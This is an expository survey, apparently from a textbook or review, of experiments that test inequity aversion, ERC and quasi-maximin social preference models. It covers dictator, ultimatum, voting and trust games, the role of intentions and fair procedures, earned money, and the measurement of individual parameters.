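Fixing the total is less of a problem in larger groups, because the models can still disagree. In the choice between (8, 17, 20) and (9, 10, 26) for the other three people, the dictator keeps 15 dollars and the total is 60 dollars either way. The ERC dictator is indifferent because they have a quarter of the total in both cases, while the Fehr-Schmidt dictator chooses (8, 17, 20) because the gaps between their payoff and the others' are smaller. With only two people, everyone else's average payoff is the other person's payoff, so we can't tell whether the dictator compares themselves with individuals or with the group.

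When the helper starts ahead and does not fall behind, a decision to help at low cost does little to distinguish the models. If the choice between (200, 700) and (600, 600) were changed to one between (200, 610) and (600, 600), helping would cost 10 instead of 100. The threshold for rho and beta would fall from 0.2 to about 0.024, and the one for b/a from about 2,590 to about 310. Almost anyone with a social preference from any of the three models would then help. When helping leaves the helper behind, a low cost makes the choice better at distinguishing the models. Choosing (750, 375) over (400, 400) costs only 25, so a small positive sigma is enough to make the helper accept, but inequity aversion of any strength would not lead to that choice.

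## Experiments that separate equity from efficiency

Charness and Rabin had 80 people in dictator games choose between (400, 400) and (750, 375), where the second number is the chooser's own payoff. Neither a selfish nor an inequity-averse person would choose (750, 375), but 39 of the 80 did.

Their 467 participants (319 in Barcelona and 148 in Berkeley) made 1,697 decisions. Each person made between two and eight choices and received the money from one or two of them, picked at random. A hundred units were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and a dollar in Berkeley. In most of the games another player moved first and might have pleased or provoked the decider. The clearest evidence about payoffs alone comes from the two-person dictator games:

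| Choice (other, self) | City | People | Share choosing the second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 400) | Berkeley | 26 | 69% |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | Barcelona | 48 | 48% |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | Berkeley | 32 | 50% |
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | Berkeley | 36 | 0% |
| (300, 600) or (700, 500) | Barcelona | 36 | 33% |
| (200, 700) or (600, 600) | Berkeley | 22 | 73% |
| (0, 800) or (400, 400) | Berkeley | 32 | 22% |

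In Charness and Rabin's experiments, nobody gave up their own 200 to cancel the unequal payoffs (800, 200). When equality cost the chooser nothing, 31 percent chose (400, 400) over (750, 400), about the highest rate of inequity aversion in the experiments.

People did care about falling behind. In Berkeley, 73 percent gave up 100 to raise the other person's payoff by 400 when this made the two equal, but in Barcelona only 33 percent did the same when it left them 200 behind. The difference probably has little to do with the two cities, since people in both split almost the same way between (400, 400) and (750, 375).

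In these games, equality cost more than raising the total, but in an experiment by Charness and Grosskopf that Charness and Rabin describe, each cost the chooser 25 pesetas. Of 108 people, 67 percent chose (1200, 600) over (625, 625), where the second number is the chooser's payoff, to raise the total. Only 12 percent chose (600, 600) over (1200, 625) for equality. Some people will give up much more of their own payoff to raise the total. Engelmann and Strobel's survey reports that 58 percent of people in a study by Kritikos and Bolle preferred (40, 10) to (10, 20), which halved their own payoff.

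### What the consistency rates measure

Charness and Rabin counted how many of the 232 choices in the table were consistent with each kind of preference, allowing parameters to differ between people within the permitted range. Social-welfare preferences were consistent with 97 percent of the choices, inequity aversion with 75 percent and self-interest with 68 percent.

These percentages depend heavily on how often a theory permits both options. Even where it permits only one, a person tossing a coin would satisfy it half the time. The expected score of such a person follows from Charness and Rabin's counts:

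| Preference | Consistent choices | Expected from coin tosses | Correct where only one option is permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-welfare | 97% | 87% | 54 of 62 |
| Inequity aversion | 75% | 77% | 49 of 106 |
| Self-interest | 68% | 56% | 132 of 206 |

Inequity aversion predicts slightly worse than a coin flip. Social-welfare preferences predict better than a coin flip by 10 percentage points, although their score of 97 percent might suggest 47. Of their 54 correct predictions, 36 are for people who kept (800, 200), which self-interest also predicts. The other 18 come from the choice between (400, 400) and (750, 400), the only one where social-welfare preferences and inequity aversion make opposite predictions. The direct test between them therefore rests on 26 Berkeley students, of whom 18 chose as social-welfare preferences predict and 8 as inequity aversion predicts. The evidence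 that inequity aversion does not describe everyone is much broader, because it includes the 39 people who chose (750, 375).

The choice of games affects the comparison just as much. If Charness and Rabin had left out the two sessions with (750, 375), inequity aversion would have fit 88 percent of the remaining choices and social-welfare preferences 95 percent. They acknowledged that comparing models on any particular set of games is somewhat arbitrary. They also designed the Berkeley games after seeing the Barcelona results, though mainly to include games that could contradict each theory.

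Their definition of inequity aversion favors the model by letting beta exceed alpha. A person with a high beta and a very low alpha might then choose (700, 500) over (300, 600). Fehr and Schmidt's own restrictions rule this out, so under them the 12 people who made that choice count against the model, and its score falls from 75 to 70 percent.

Charness and Rabin also used all 903 choices by dictators and second movers to estimate a single rho and sigma for everyone. They treated departures from the best option as errors that become rarer as they become more costly. The estimate of rho was 0.42, so the average person who is ahead will give up a dollar if the other person gains more than about $1.36. The estimate of sigma was −0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A formula that ignored the other person's payoff when that person was ahead fitted the data almost as well.

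The regression thus supports neither Fehr and Schmidt's negative sigma nor the positive sigma that the consistency rates seem to favour. An average near zero can combine people with positive and negative weights, and this one also includes people whom the first mover had just treated badly. Allowing for bad treatment raised sigma only to 0.02. But the pooled estimates fit the dictator games poorly. They imply that 48 percent of people would choose (750, 400) over (400, 400), but 69 percent did. They also imply that 6 percent would choose (0, 0) over (800, 200), although nobody did.

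Quasi-maximin preferences fit less well when the decider's own payoff is not at stake. Twenty-four deciders chose between (400, 400) and (750, 375) for two other people, and 54 percent of them chose (750, 375). The quasi-maximin model can explain the other 46 percent only if they cared almost exclusively about the lowest payoff, with a delta above 13/14. It seems more likely that some of them disliked inequality between the two recipients, a motive that none of the three models includes. When the unequal option was (1200, 0), only 4 of 22 deciders chose it.

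### Choosing for a richer and a poorer person

Engelmann and Strobel ran their experiments at the end of lectures in introductory economics courses at Humboldt University in Berlin, with 586 students in three sessions between 1998 and 2001. Each student made one choice among three allocations for three people. The decision sheet showed the total of each allocation and the average payoff of the other two people, so students didn't have to calculate them, but this may also have drawn attention to the total. Everyone chose as if they were the decider, and a random draw later determined whose choice counted.

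In what they called taxation games, the decider was a middle earner with a fixed payoff who could redistribute between a richer and a poorer person. Engelmann and Strobel made redistribution raise the total in one version and lower it in the other. Sixty-eight students played each:

| Effect of helping the poorer person | Fehr-Schmidt choice | Middle option | ERC choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the total (decider gets 5.6 marks) | (8.2, 4.6): 83.8% | (8.8, 3.6): 10.3% | (9.4, 2.6): 5.9% |
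| Lowers the total (decider gets 6.4 marks) | (7.4, 3.8): 36.7% | (8.4, 3.2): 23.5% | (9.4, 2.6): 39.7% |

The equity models make the same prediction in both rows, but the share of students who chose as Fehr and Schmidt predict fell by more than half when that choice no longer had the largest total payoff. The total payoff clearly influenced many of these students.

Combining the two versions cancels the effect of the total. In the combined data, 60 percent of choices match the Fehr-Schmidt model and 23 percent match ERC. Engelmann and Strobel repeated both versions with larger differences in shares, so that one option gave the decider exactly a third of the total. The results hardly changed, so ERC's poor result is not just due to differences too small to notice. Of the 18 students in the original versions who gave fairness as their reason, 17 chose the Fehr-Schmidt allocation. The only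 one who mentioned relative payoffs wanted the largest share possible.

The Fehr-Schmidt choice in these games also gives the poorest person the most, so maximin might explain the model's success. A game with a rich decider separates the two explanations. The decider receives 12 marks and chooses between (11, 2), (8, 3) and (5, 4) for the other two people. Inequity aversion favours (11, 2), because the gaps to the decider add up to 11 marks, compared with 15 under (5, 4). Only 27 percent of 30 students chose (11, 2), while 53 percent chose (5, 4), which has the highest minimum and the lowest total. A competitive person would also choose (5, 4), but nine of the ten students who mentioned fairness chose it, so competitiveness probably does not explain most of their choices.

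The Fehr-Schmidt model had its worst result in the game where each of the three models predicts a different choice. Of 30 students, 70 percent chose (16, 5), the Charness-Rabin option, and 27 percent chose (13, 3), the ERC option. Only one student chose (10, 1), the Fehr-Schmidt option, which gives both of the other people the least money.

Engelmann and Strobel called this an envy game and ran it again with the decider's own money at stake. In one version the decider received 7 marks with (16, 5), 8 with (13, 3) and 9 with (10, 1). Although self-interest and the Fehr-Schmidt model now both favoured (10, 1), 23 of 30 students gave up 2 marks to choose (16, 5). Only 18 of 30 did so when it cost them half as much, an odd result that may well be due to chance in groups of 30.

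The case for quasi-maximin preferences is weaker when the decider is the poorest. The decider always gets 4 marks and chooses whether the other two people get (14, 5), (11, 6) or (8, 7). The lowest payoff is the decider's in every case, so any concern for the total favours (14, 5). Sixty percent of 30 students chose it, but a third chose (8, 7). They may have disliked being so far behind, wanted to do well in comparison, or cared about the second-poorest person. Choosing (8, 7) over (14, 5) takes 6 marks from the richest person and gives 2 to the second-poorest, so the last motive would explain the choice only if a mark for the second-poorest counted at least three times as much as a mark for the richest.

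Subjects may have favored the largest total partly because they did not know which role they would get. Engelmann and Strobel checked this by assigning roles in advance in two games. The share choosing the largest total fell from 60 to 50 percent in the game where the decider was poorest and from 40 to 33 percent in a taxation game. Neither change was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

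### The dispute over the pooled regression

Engelmann and Strobel then combined the games in a regression that estimates how much each motive affects the odds of choosing an option. Each extra mark for the poorest person raised the odds by 49 percent, and each extra mark in the total raised them by 23 percent. Payoff gaps with richer and poorer people had no significant effect once the regression included these two motives. When they left out the lowest payoff, inequity aversion as Fehr and Schmidt measure it became highly significant. They concluded that the Fehr-Schmidt model had done well in the taxation games because it favoured the same options as maximin.

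Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, objected that the regression could not separate these motives. In a group of three,

total = 3 × own payoff + gaps to richer people − gaps to poorer people.

Any three of these quantities determine the fourth, so a regression cannot include all of them. Engelmann and Strobel had left out the decider's own payoff. Fehr and colleagues pointed out that leaving out the total instead makes the gap to richer people highly significant, and that the choice between these versions is arbitrary.

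The algebra is correct, but it does not help inequity aversion. The versions are the same fitted model written in different terms, so the published estimates for one can be converted into estimates for another. When the total is left out, the gap to richer people has a positive weight, so, other things equal, the students favoured options that put richer people further ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's alpha requires the opposite. With the decider's own payoff fixed, wanting a larger total is the same as wanting both richer and poorer people to have more, so no regression on these variables could distinguish the two.

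Fehr and colleagues' stronger objection was that the regression estimates the preferences of an average person. A third of the students in the poorest position chose the most equal option, and in Fehr and Schmidt's theory a minority of that size can change how a whole group behaves.

### Economics students and everyone else

The main argument of Fehr and colleagues concerned who had taken part. They suspected that people who choose to study economics care unusually strongly about efficiency, or learn to do so. They repeated two of Engelmann and Strobel's games with other groups, telling participants their roles in advance. One was the game with the poorest decider. In the other, a middle earner with 9 marks chose between (21, 3), (17, 4) and (13, 5). The table shows the percentages who chose the largest total and the most equal payoffs:

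| Group | People | Middle earner: (21, 3) | Middle earner: (13, 5) | Poorest: (14, 5) | Poorest: (8, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, economics (Engelmann and Strobel) | 30 per game | 40 | 37 | 60 | 33 |
| Munich, economics and business | 109 | 66 | 23 | 58 | 28 |
| Munich, other subjects | 83 | 27 | 58 | 25 | 54 |
| Zurich, economics and business | 58 | 53 | 31 | 53 | 31 |
| Zurich, law and medical students and bank employees | 162 | 38 | 48 | 33 | 52 |
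| Zurich, other college students | 36 | – | – | 22 | 56 |

In the game with the poorest decider, 56 percent of the 167 economics and business students in the combined Munich and Zurich groups chose the largest total, and 29 percent chose the most equal payoffs. Among the 281 other participants, 29 percent chose the largest total and 53 percent the most equal payoffs. The 62 bank employees, who had no college education, chose much as the law and medical students did. Fehr and Schmidt's earlier reply to Engelmann and Strobel, *The Role of Equality, Efficiency, and Rawlsian Motives in Social Preferences*, reported that adult academics and senior citizens also valued equality more than efficiency.

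Women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose the most equal option. After controlling for gender, economists were still about 25 points less likely to choose it than other people. Fehr and colleagues also measured political attitudes among the economists and the larger group of non-economists in Zurich, and found that people on the right chose the most equal option about as often as people on the left.

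In 2006 the *American Economic Review* published comments by Fehr, Naef and Schmidt and by Bolton and Ockenfels, and a reply by Engelmann and Strobel. In their later survey, Engelmann and Strobel accepted that efficiency might matter less to non-economists than their results had suggested, but doubted that its importance was minor. They noted that their students were only in the second or third week of the course, so teaching could hardly explain the students' choices. They also pointed out that Charness and Rabin's Berkeley participants were not economics students, yet their choices strongly supported quasi-maximin preferences.

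The comparison with Berkeley is not very convincing, because Charness and Rabin used different games and far fewer people per game. A study by Kamas and Preston, which Engelmann and Strobel discuss, is more relevant because it used ten games of the same three-person type. Kamas and Preston classified 20 percent of economics majors as inequity-averse, compared with 35 percent of students outside economics and business. But most of the economics majors were men, and Engelmann and Strobel attribute the difference mainly to gender. Fehr and colleagues had already controlled for gender in their larger sample and still found a big effect, so the subject a person studies probably matters, though perhaps less than their raw percentages suggest.

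These results undermine the claim that inequity aversion plays little part in simple distribution choices, but they do not show that most non-economists have Fehr-Schmidt preferences. In the game with the middle earner, maximin also favours (13, 5). In the game with the poorest decider, competitive people and people with a very strong concern for the second-poorest also choose (8, 7). The deciders' own payoffs never changed, so their choices show which allocation they preferred but not how much they would have paid for it.

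Fehr and colleagues also tested whether people make different distributional choices when they see each other as opponents. They had economics students play an ultimatum game before the two distribution games, and the share choosing the largest total fell by 25 percentage points in one and 15 in the other. Engelmann and Strobel report that when von der Twer tried to replicate this with an ultimatum game and several other strategic games, the share rose slightly. The effect may be real in some settings, but it is not a reliable reason to dismiss efficiency as a motive in strategic games.

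### Voting and bargaining over payoffs

Bolton and Ockenfels based their comment on voting experiments in which groups of three chose by majority between an efficient and an equal distribution. *The Behavioral Tradeoff between Efficiency and Equity when a Majority Rules* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2004) reports that people who voted against their own interest did so for equity about twice as often as for efficiency, even though those who did so for efficiency gave up less money on average. Nearly half of the voters whose own payoff was not affected opposed an option that would have made someone else richer and nobody poorer. Opposition was much weaker when a fair random draw decided who gained.

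Engelmann and Strobel answered that the efficient options had increased the total payoff only modestly, while the equal options had removed inequality completely. They also noted that their own games had never included a perfectly equal allocation, and that people in ultimatum games insist more on fairness when an exactly equal split is available. Both points are reasonable, but people do not always choose a perfectly equal option. When Charness and Grosskopf offered (625, 625), two thirds of people gave up some of their own money for an alternative that nearly doubled the other person's payoff. The size of the gain in the total is therefore probably the more important difference.

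Results from later experiments are also mixed. Sauermann (2010) studied majority decisions and found that ERC described the results best, although it does poorly in three-person dictator games. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) had pairs bargain over a set of possible payoffs. The pairs avoided equal payoffs when another option was better for at least one player and worse for neither. Even when equal payoffs were Pareto efficient, many pairs chose unequal payoffs with a larger total, and they did so more often when the unequal option offered one player a larger payoff.

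### Tripled gifts and direct tests

A desire to raise the total payoff could also explain behaviour in the trust game. A trustor may send money because they expect some of it back, or because they like that the experimenter triples it. Cox (2004) separated these motives with the tripled-gift dictator game, in which recipients cannot return anything. In that game, 19 of 30 dictators sent money.

The dictators sent $3.60 on average, according to Cox and Sadiraj, while trustors in the original trust game sent $5.16. If the two groups are comparable, trust might not be needed to explain about 70 percent of what trustors send. This estimate is rough because the experiments took place in different laboratories. Still, the efficiency of the gift seems to matter. Cox and Sadiraj note that dictators in an earlier double-blind experiment sent only a dollar on average when gifts were not tripled.

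In a variation that Cox and Sadiraj reported in 2005, dictators could also take up to $5 from the other person. Of 32 dictators, 22 took money and only 3 gave any. The same preferences could produce giving in the original game and taking in this one, because taking a dollar adds a full dollar to the dictator's payoff, while giving triples the money. An egocentric altruist with a w and c of 0.5, who sends $2.38 when taking is impossible, prefers taking $5 to either giving or doing nothing. An inequity-averse dictator with a beta above 0.5 would have left both people with $10, as 7 dictators did.

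Cox and Sadiraj also designed two tests of quasi-maximin preferences, each with a dictator and three other people. In one, only the total and the division among the others vary, while the lowest payoff stays the same. In the other, the total stays the same and the lowest payoff varies. The dictator receives 15 dollars in every case, including a 5-dollar show-up fee:

| Test | Payoffs of the other three | Total | Chosen by | Predicted by |
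|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (33 dictators) | (5, 11, 11) | 42 | 15% | Fehr-Schmidt |
| | (5, 20, 20) | 60 | 70% | ERC |
| | (5, 7, 38) | 65 | 15% | Charness-Rabin |
| Maximin (32 dictators) | (5, 20, 20) | 60 | 6% | – |
| | (8, 17, 20) | 60 | 88% | Fehr-Schmidt |
| | (9, 10, 26) | 60 | 6% | Charness-Rabin |

Cox and Sadiraj credited ERC with the 15 percent who chose (5, 11, 11), because they used one half as the equal share. In a group of four, an equal share is a quarter, which is what the dictator has under (5, 20, 20), so ERC predicts that option, the most popular choice. But dictators probably did not choose it for that reason. ERC predicts indifference in the test of maximin, yet 28 of 32 chose the same option.

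The results count more against the exact Charness-Rabin formula than against the motives behind it. In the test of efficiency, 85 percent of dictators did not choose the allocation with the lowest total. Most of them refused only the last increase in the total, which takes 13 dollars from one person to give another 18. In the test of maximin, nearly everyone raised the lowest payoff from 5 to 8 dollars but refused to raise it to 9 when this took 7 dollars from the second-poorest person and gave 6 to the richest. Engelmann and Strobel found the same thing in five-player games run over the internet, where fewer people made the quasi-maximin choice if it cost the second-poorest person a lot.

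Caring about everyone, and more about those with less, explains these choices better than caring about the total and the single lowest payoff. An egocentric altruist with w and c both equal to 0.5 makes the most popular choice in both tests. But when they are the poorest, the same person would choose (14, 5) over (8, 7), which most economists did but most other people did not. To choose (8, 7), an egocentric altruist would need a c of about −2 or lower. At −2, they would value a dollar for another person eight times as much if that person's payoff were half as large.

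## Intentions, fair procedures and earned money

In their basic form, all three models rank outcomes only by how much money each person ends up with. They therefore predict that someone who prefers (750, 375) to (400, 400) will choose it whether the other person has just done them a favour, treated them badly or done nothing. They also predict that an unequal outcome will be equally acceptable whether a person chose it or a coin toss produced it, and that it will not matter who worked for the money. Charness and Rabin extend their basic model with a parameter, theta, that lowers the weight on the payoff of someone who has misbehaved.

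### The same choice after different moves

Charness and Rabin tested this assumption by giving people identical choices with different histories. In some games the other person could first take a fixed allocation, and the decider's choice counted only if the other person turned it down.

| Allocation the other person turned down | City | People | Share choosing (750, 375) over (400, 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
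| None (no first move) | Barcelona | 48 | 48% |
| None (no first move) | Berkeley | 32 | 50% |
| (725, 0) | Barcelona | 42 | 38% |
| (800, 0) | Barcelona | 42 | 38% |
| (750, 0) | Berkeley | 36 | 39% |
| (550, 550) | Barcelona | 44 | 7% |
| (550, 550) | Berkeley | 22 | 18% |

Turning down (550, 550) is selfish, because it leaves the decider worse off and benefits the other person only if the decider then makes a sacrifice. The share of deciders who made this sacrifice fell from 48 to 7 percent in Barcelona and from 50 to 18 percent in Berkeley, although their options were the same as before.

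Turning down (800, 0) is generous because the decider then gets at least 375 instead of nothing, and the other person cannot earn more by doing so. But deciders were less likely to choose (750, 375) after this generous move than when the other person had made no move. The drop may be due to chance, but it certainly doesn't show gratitude. Charness and Rabin suggest that people may feel less responsible for an outcome when someone else has helped determine it.

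A favour may still make people less envious. After the other person had turned down (750, 0), only 6 percent of deciders chose (400, 400) over (750, 400), compared with 31 percent when there was no first move, though the 6 percent comes from a single session of 36 people. After the selfish move, 33 percent chose (400, 400), about as many as with no first move. So most people treated selfishly would no longer pay 25 to help, but most did not withhold 350 when doing so was free.

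Charness and Rabin's estimate of theta, about 0.11, means that misbehaviour lowers rho from 0.42 to 0.31 and sigma from 0.02 to −0.09. Together with their estimate of how noisy choices are, these weights predict that 44 percent of people will choose (750, 375) when there is no first move and 30 percent will after misbehaviour. The actual shares, with the two cities combined, were 49 and 11 percent. They also predict that 10 percent will choose (0, 0) over (800, 200) after misbehaviour, and 6 of 58 people did. The estimate fits costly retaliation well but greatly understates how readily people stop helping.

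In two three-person games, the wish to punish was stronger than any distributional motive. Payoffs are listed with the first mover's first and the decider's last. The first mover turned down (800, 800, 800), and the decider then got 400 whatever they chose. One game offered the decider (100, 1200, 400) or (1200, 200, 400), and the other offered (200, 1200, 400) or (1200, 100, 400). The Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin models predict that deciders will choose the option in which the poorest person gets 200. The Bolton-Ockenfels model predicts that they will choose the one in which that person gets 100, because the smaller total raises the decider's share. But 30 of the 36 deciders chose the option that made the first mover the poorest, so each model failed in one of the two games.

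### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) applied the same idea to a small ultimatum game in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*. The proposer had only two possible offers, one of which was always (8, 2). According to Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey, 45 percent of responders rejected (8, 2) when the proposer could have offered (5, 5), but only 9 percent rejected it when the alternative was (10, 0). In both cases the responder chose between (8, 2) and (0, 0), so under the Fehr-Schmidt model a responder should make the same decision both times, rejecting if alpha is above one third and accepting if it is lower.

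The 9 percent rejection rate may understate how many responders disliked the gap in payoffs. A proposer who could have offered (10, 0) was being relatively kind, and some responders may have accepted for that reason. A significant number of responders also rejected (8, 2) when the proposer had no alternative, which suggests that they disliked the inequality itself.

In another experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, rejecting an offer took 2 from each player, so it could not narrow the gap between them. Rejecting (8, 2) left (6, 0). Nineteen percent of responders still rejected, compared with 56 percent under the usual rules. Fehr and Schmidt infer that about a third of rejections come from a pure wish to punish. The true share may be higher, because giving up 2 took only 2 from the proposer instead of 8, and some responders who wanted to punish may have found this too expensive.

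Theta cannot explain these rejections either. The weights on the two payoffs in Charness and Rabin's two-person formula add up to 1, so taking 2 from each player lowers the responder's utility by 2, however large theta is. Their reciprocal-fairness model can explain the rejections, because it subtracts a penalty for the proposer's payoff without giving the responder's own payoff more weight. If lambda and delta were both 0.5 and the responder had no concern left for the proposer, the responder would reject if f × d were above 2.

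People also retaliate less when nobody is to blame. In an experiment by Offerman, people were 67 percent more likely to reduce another player's payoff if that player had made a low offer than if a computer had made it. Kagel, Kim and Moser had players bargain over chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. Responders rejected unequal divisions of the money much more often if they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference. But some people paid to reduce the other player's payoff even in experiments where chance determined the harmful move.

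The evidence on rewarding kindness is more mixed. In Cox's experiments, trustees returned about a third more than people who had received the same amounts from the experimenter. McCabe, Rigdon and Smith found that two thirds of second movers responded kindly to a kind first move, but only one third did so if the first mover had been forced to make it. In a 1998 experiment by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, the first mover could give up 100 to add 400 to the second mover's payoff. Second movers were no more generous after this favour than when the first mover had no choice. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that intentions matter less for rewards than for punishments.

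### Fair and unfair lotteries

Suppose a proposer can offer (8, 2), (2, 8) or a coin toss between them. The proposer chooses the toss and wins, and the responder can still reject. To a Fehr-Schmidt responder with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6, (8, 2) is worth 2 − 6 = −4, so this responder rejects it, just as if the proposer had chosen it directly. An ERC responder sees the same 20 percent share in both cases. Neither model accounts for the responder's equal chance of getting 8.

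The problem remains if the responder evaluates the toss before the coin lands. Since (2, 8) is worth 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 to this responder, the toss is worth the average of 4.4 and −4, or 0.2, while an equal split is worth 5. The toss has a low value because one player will end up ahead whichever way the coin lands. If the responder compared average payoffs instead, the toss would count as (5, 5) and be as good as an equal split.

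In an experiment reported in *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) found that responders were more willing to accept an unfavourable division from a random draw than one that the proposer had chosen directly. Adding a fair lottery to the proposer's options led to similar patterns of acceptance and rejection as adding an equal split, so a fair lottery seems to be an acceptable substitute for an equal division.

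In a second game, chance alone determined the offer, and responders accepted an unequal outcome more readily when the draw was unbiased. Retaliation against the proposer cannot explain this, because the proposer made no decision. Bolton and colleagues concluded that no existing model of fairness or reciprocity captured their results. They extended ERC to cover procedures after seeing the data, so the extended model's fit to those data is not independent evidence for it.

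Later theories by Trautmann, Krawczyk and Saito measure equality by what people can expect before chance intervenes. Sugden and Wang (2020), in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*, object that a procedure can be fair without a lottery. When two people compete under rules that treat them alike, the winner has tried to defeat the loser, but the loser need not think this unfair. In their experiment, players first competed under fair or biased rules and could then take each other's assets, at a cost that left the players worse off overall. When results were equally unequal, players took more if the rules had been biased. Surprisingly, this was also true of the players whom the bias had favoured, which is hard to explain as revenge for unfair treatment.

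### Earned money

In most dictator games, the experimenter gives the dictator money that neither player has earned. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) made dictators earn it first by answering exam questions. Most then gave nothing, and nearly all gave nothing when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. In a similar experiment by List and Cherry that Fehr and Schmidt describe, about 90 percent of dictators who had earned their money in a quiz gave none of it away, compared with about a third in ordinary dictator games.

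The possible allocations are the same whether or not the dictator earned the money, so a dictator with a beta of 0.6 should still give half. One remedy is to measure inequity from a standard of fairness other than equality. If two people have earned 7 and 3 dollars, the model could treat (3, 7) as the fair outcome for the higher earner. A dictator who has earned all 10 dollars could then keep everything without feeling that they have more than is fair. Fehr and Charness accept that equity does not always mean equality.

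Earning also changes how people respond to others. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues that Sugden and Wang discuss, players competed in a general-knowledge quiz to become the proposer in an ultimatum game. Proposers who had won the role offered less, and responders were willing to accept less. In another game, the proposer demands a share of the responder's income, and the responder can destroy some of that income before the proposer collects. When proposers demanded more than 80 percent, responders who had earned their income destroyed more of it than those who had received it from the experimenter. When proposers demanded less than 80 percent, responders who had earned their income destroyed less.

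It is harder to say what people think someone has earned. In a common design, several people produce something separately, the experimenter pools the proceeds, and a dictator divides them. Dictators might reward effort, skill or the value of what each person produced. If two people work equally hard and one of them is lucky, a dictator who rewards effort would share the gain from luck between them, while one who rewards output would let the lucky person keep it. Fehr and Charness report large cultural differences in how luck affects people's views of fairness, and cognitive biases in how people judge merit. Researchers who add an entitlement term to a model would therefore need evidence about the standard each person applies. If they chose the standard after seeing the results, they could explain almost any division.

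### Payoffs as a stand-in for reciprocity

A model that ignores intentions may still be a useful approximation. When retaliation also narrows the gap in payoffs, as it usually does in the standard games, inequity aversion predicts much the same behaviour as reciprocity. It is also far easier to apply, because models of intentions require assumptions about what each player believes the other believes. In Rabin's model, for example, an equilibrium of the ultimatum game can include offers above half of the sum, which people almost never make.

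Inequity aversion can explain some punishment that ordinary reciprocity cannot. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) gave a dictator 100 tokens, a recipient none and an observer 50. The observer could pay 1 token to take 3 from the dictator, and about 60 percent did so when the dictator gave less than half. The observers had no mistreatment of their own to retaliate for. If the dictator gives nothing, each token spent on punishment narrows the observer's gap to the dictator by 2 and the gap to the recipient by 1. A Fehr-Schmidt observer therefore punishes if alpha + beta/2 is above 1, which is true of 40 percent of Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population. An ERC observer never punishes, because 50 tokens is a third of the total.

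Charness and Rabin thought their results counted against using inequity aversion as a convenient proxy for reciprocity. Among choices people made after another player's move, inequity aversion correctly predicted 68 percent, self-interest 72 percent and social-welfare preferences 84 percent, counting for each model only the cases where it permitted a single option.

The approximation fails most clearly when people can punish without reducing inequality. In one of Charness and Rabin's games, the first mover could turn down (100, 1000) and leave the decider to choose between (75, 125) and (125, 125). In another, the first mover could turn down (450, 900) and leave a choice between (200, 400) and (400, 400). About 35 percent of deciders chose the unequal option, which lowered the first mover's payoff without raising their own. Across all the games, people took 22 percent of their opportunities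 to hurt someone while increasing inequality, and 15 percent of their opportunities to do so while reducing it. But these two games, where hurting the other person was free, account for 20 of the 21 cases that increased inequality, so the comparison is not good evidence that people prefer punishments that widen the gap.

Using payoffs as a proxy also makes it risky to apply an estimate from one setting to another. Fehr and Charness cite a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) in which the average alpha is about 0.27 in dictator experiments and 0.73 in strategic games. The higher figure probably includes some retaliation. A person with an alpha of 0.73 would choose (0, 0) over (8, 2) even if nobody had provoked them, while a person with an alpha of 0.27 would choose (8, 2).

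## How people differ and how stable their parameters are

An average alpha or beta predicts a group's behaviour poorly. Suppose a public-goods game pays each member half of every dollar in the pot, so that only people with a beta above 0.5 are willing to contribute. If everyone has a beta of 0.3, nobody contributes. If half the people have a beta of 0.6 and the other half zero, the average is the same, but half of them would match others' contributions. To predict behaviour, a researcher has to know how people differ, and so has to measure each person's parameters separately.

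### Measuring one person

The simplest method is a menu of choices in which the cost of equality changes from line to line. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, gave each person 21 choices between keeping 20 pounds, (0, 20), and an equal allocation (x, x), with x running from 0 to 20. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, (0, 20) is worth 20 − 20 × beta and (x, x) is worth x. A person who is indifferent between them has

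beta = 1 − x/20.

A person's beta can be estimated from where they switch in the menu. Someone who prefers (0, 20) to (11, 11) but prefers (12, 12) to (0, 20) is indifferent between (0, 20) and (x, x) for some x between 11 and 12. Taking the midpoint, 11.5, gives a beta of 0.425.

To measure alpha, Blanco and colleagues asked the same people which ultimatum offers they would accept out of 20 pounds. If s is the offer at which a person is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, alpha is s/(20 − 2s), so someone who rejects 6 pounds and accepts 7 has an s of about 6.5 and an alpha of about 0.93. The method is imprecise at the extremes. A person who accepts an offer of zero may have an alpha of zero or may like others to be richer than they are, and a person who rejects everything below an equal split may have any alpha from 4.5 upwards.

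A switching point gives one number per person and cannot show whether utility is curved. Andreoni and Miller, and later Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, instead let dictators choose among many divisions of a budget and varied the price of giving. Both teams fitted a utility function, described by Fehr and Charness, with a weight w on the other person's payoff and a curvature c. It has the same form as Cox and Sadiraj's egocentric altruism, except that w may be 1 or more. If c and w are both 1, the dictator cares only about the total payoff. As c falls towards minus infinity, the dictator comes to care only about the lower payoff.

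Suppose two dictators each have $10 and a w of 1, but one has a c of 0.5 and the other a c of −1. When giving a dollar costs a dollar, both split the money equally, so their choices at that price alone can't distinguish them. If each dollar they give up instead brings the other person $2, the first dictator gives up $6.67, keeping $3.33 while the other person gets $13.33. The second gives up only $4.14, keeping $5.86 while the other person gets $8.28. At the lower price, the first spends more on giving because each dollar given up now increases the total, and the second spends less because equality now costs less.

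Varying the budget also tests whether a person's preferences are consistent. If someone chooses A when B costs less, and chooses B when A costs less, no utility function that values money can explain both choices. Blanco and colleagues report that most of Andreoni and Miller's subjects passed such tests. Those subjects were therefore consistent across versions of the dictator game, but this does not show that they would be consistent in other games.

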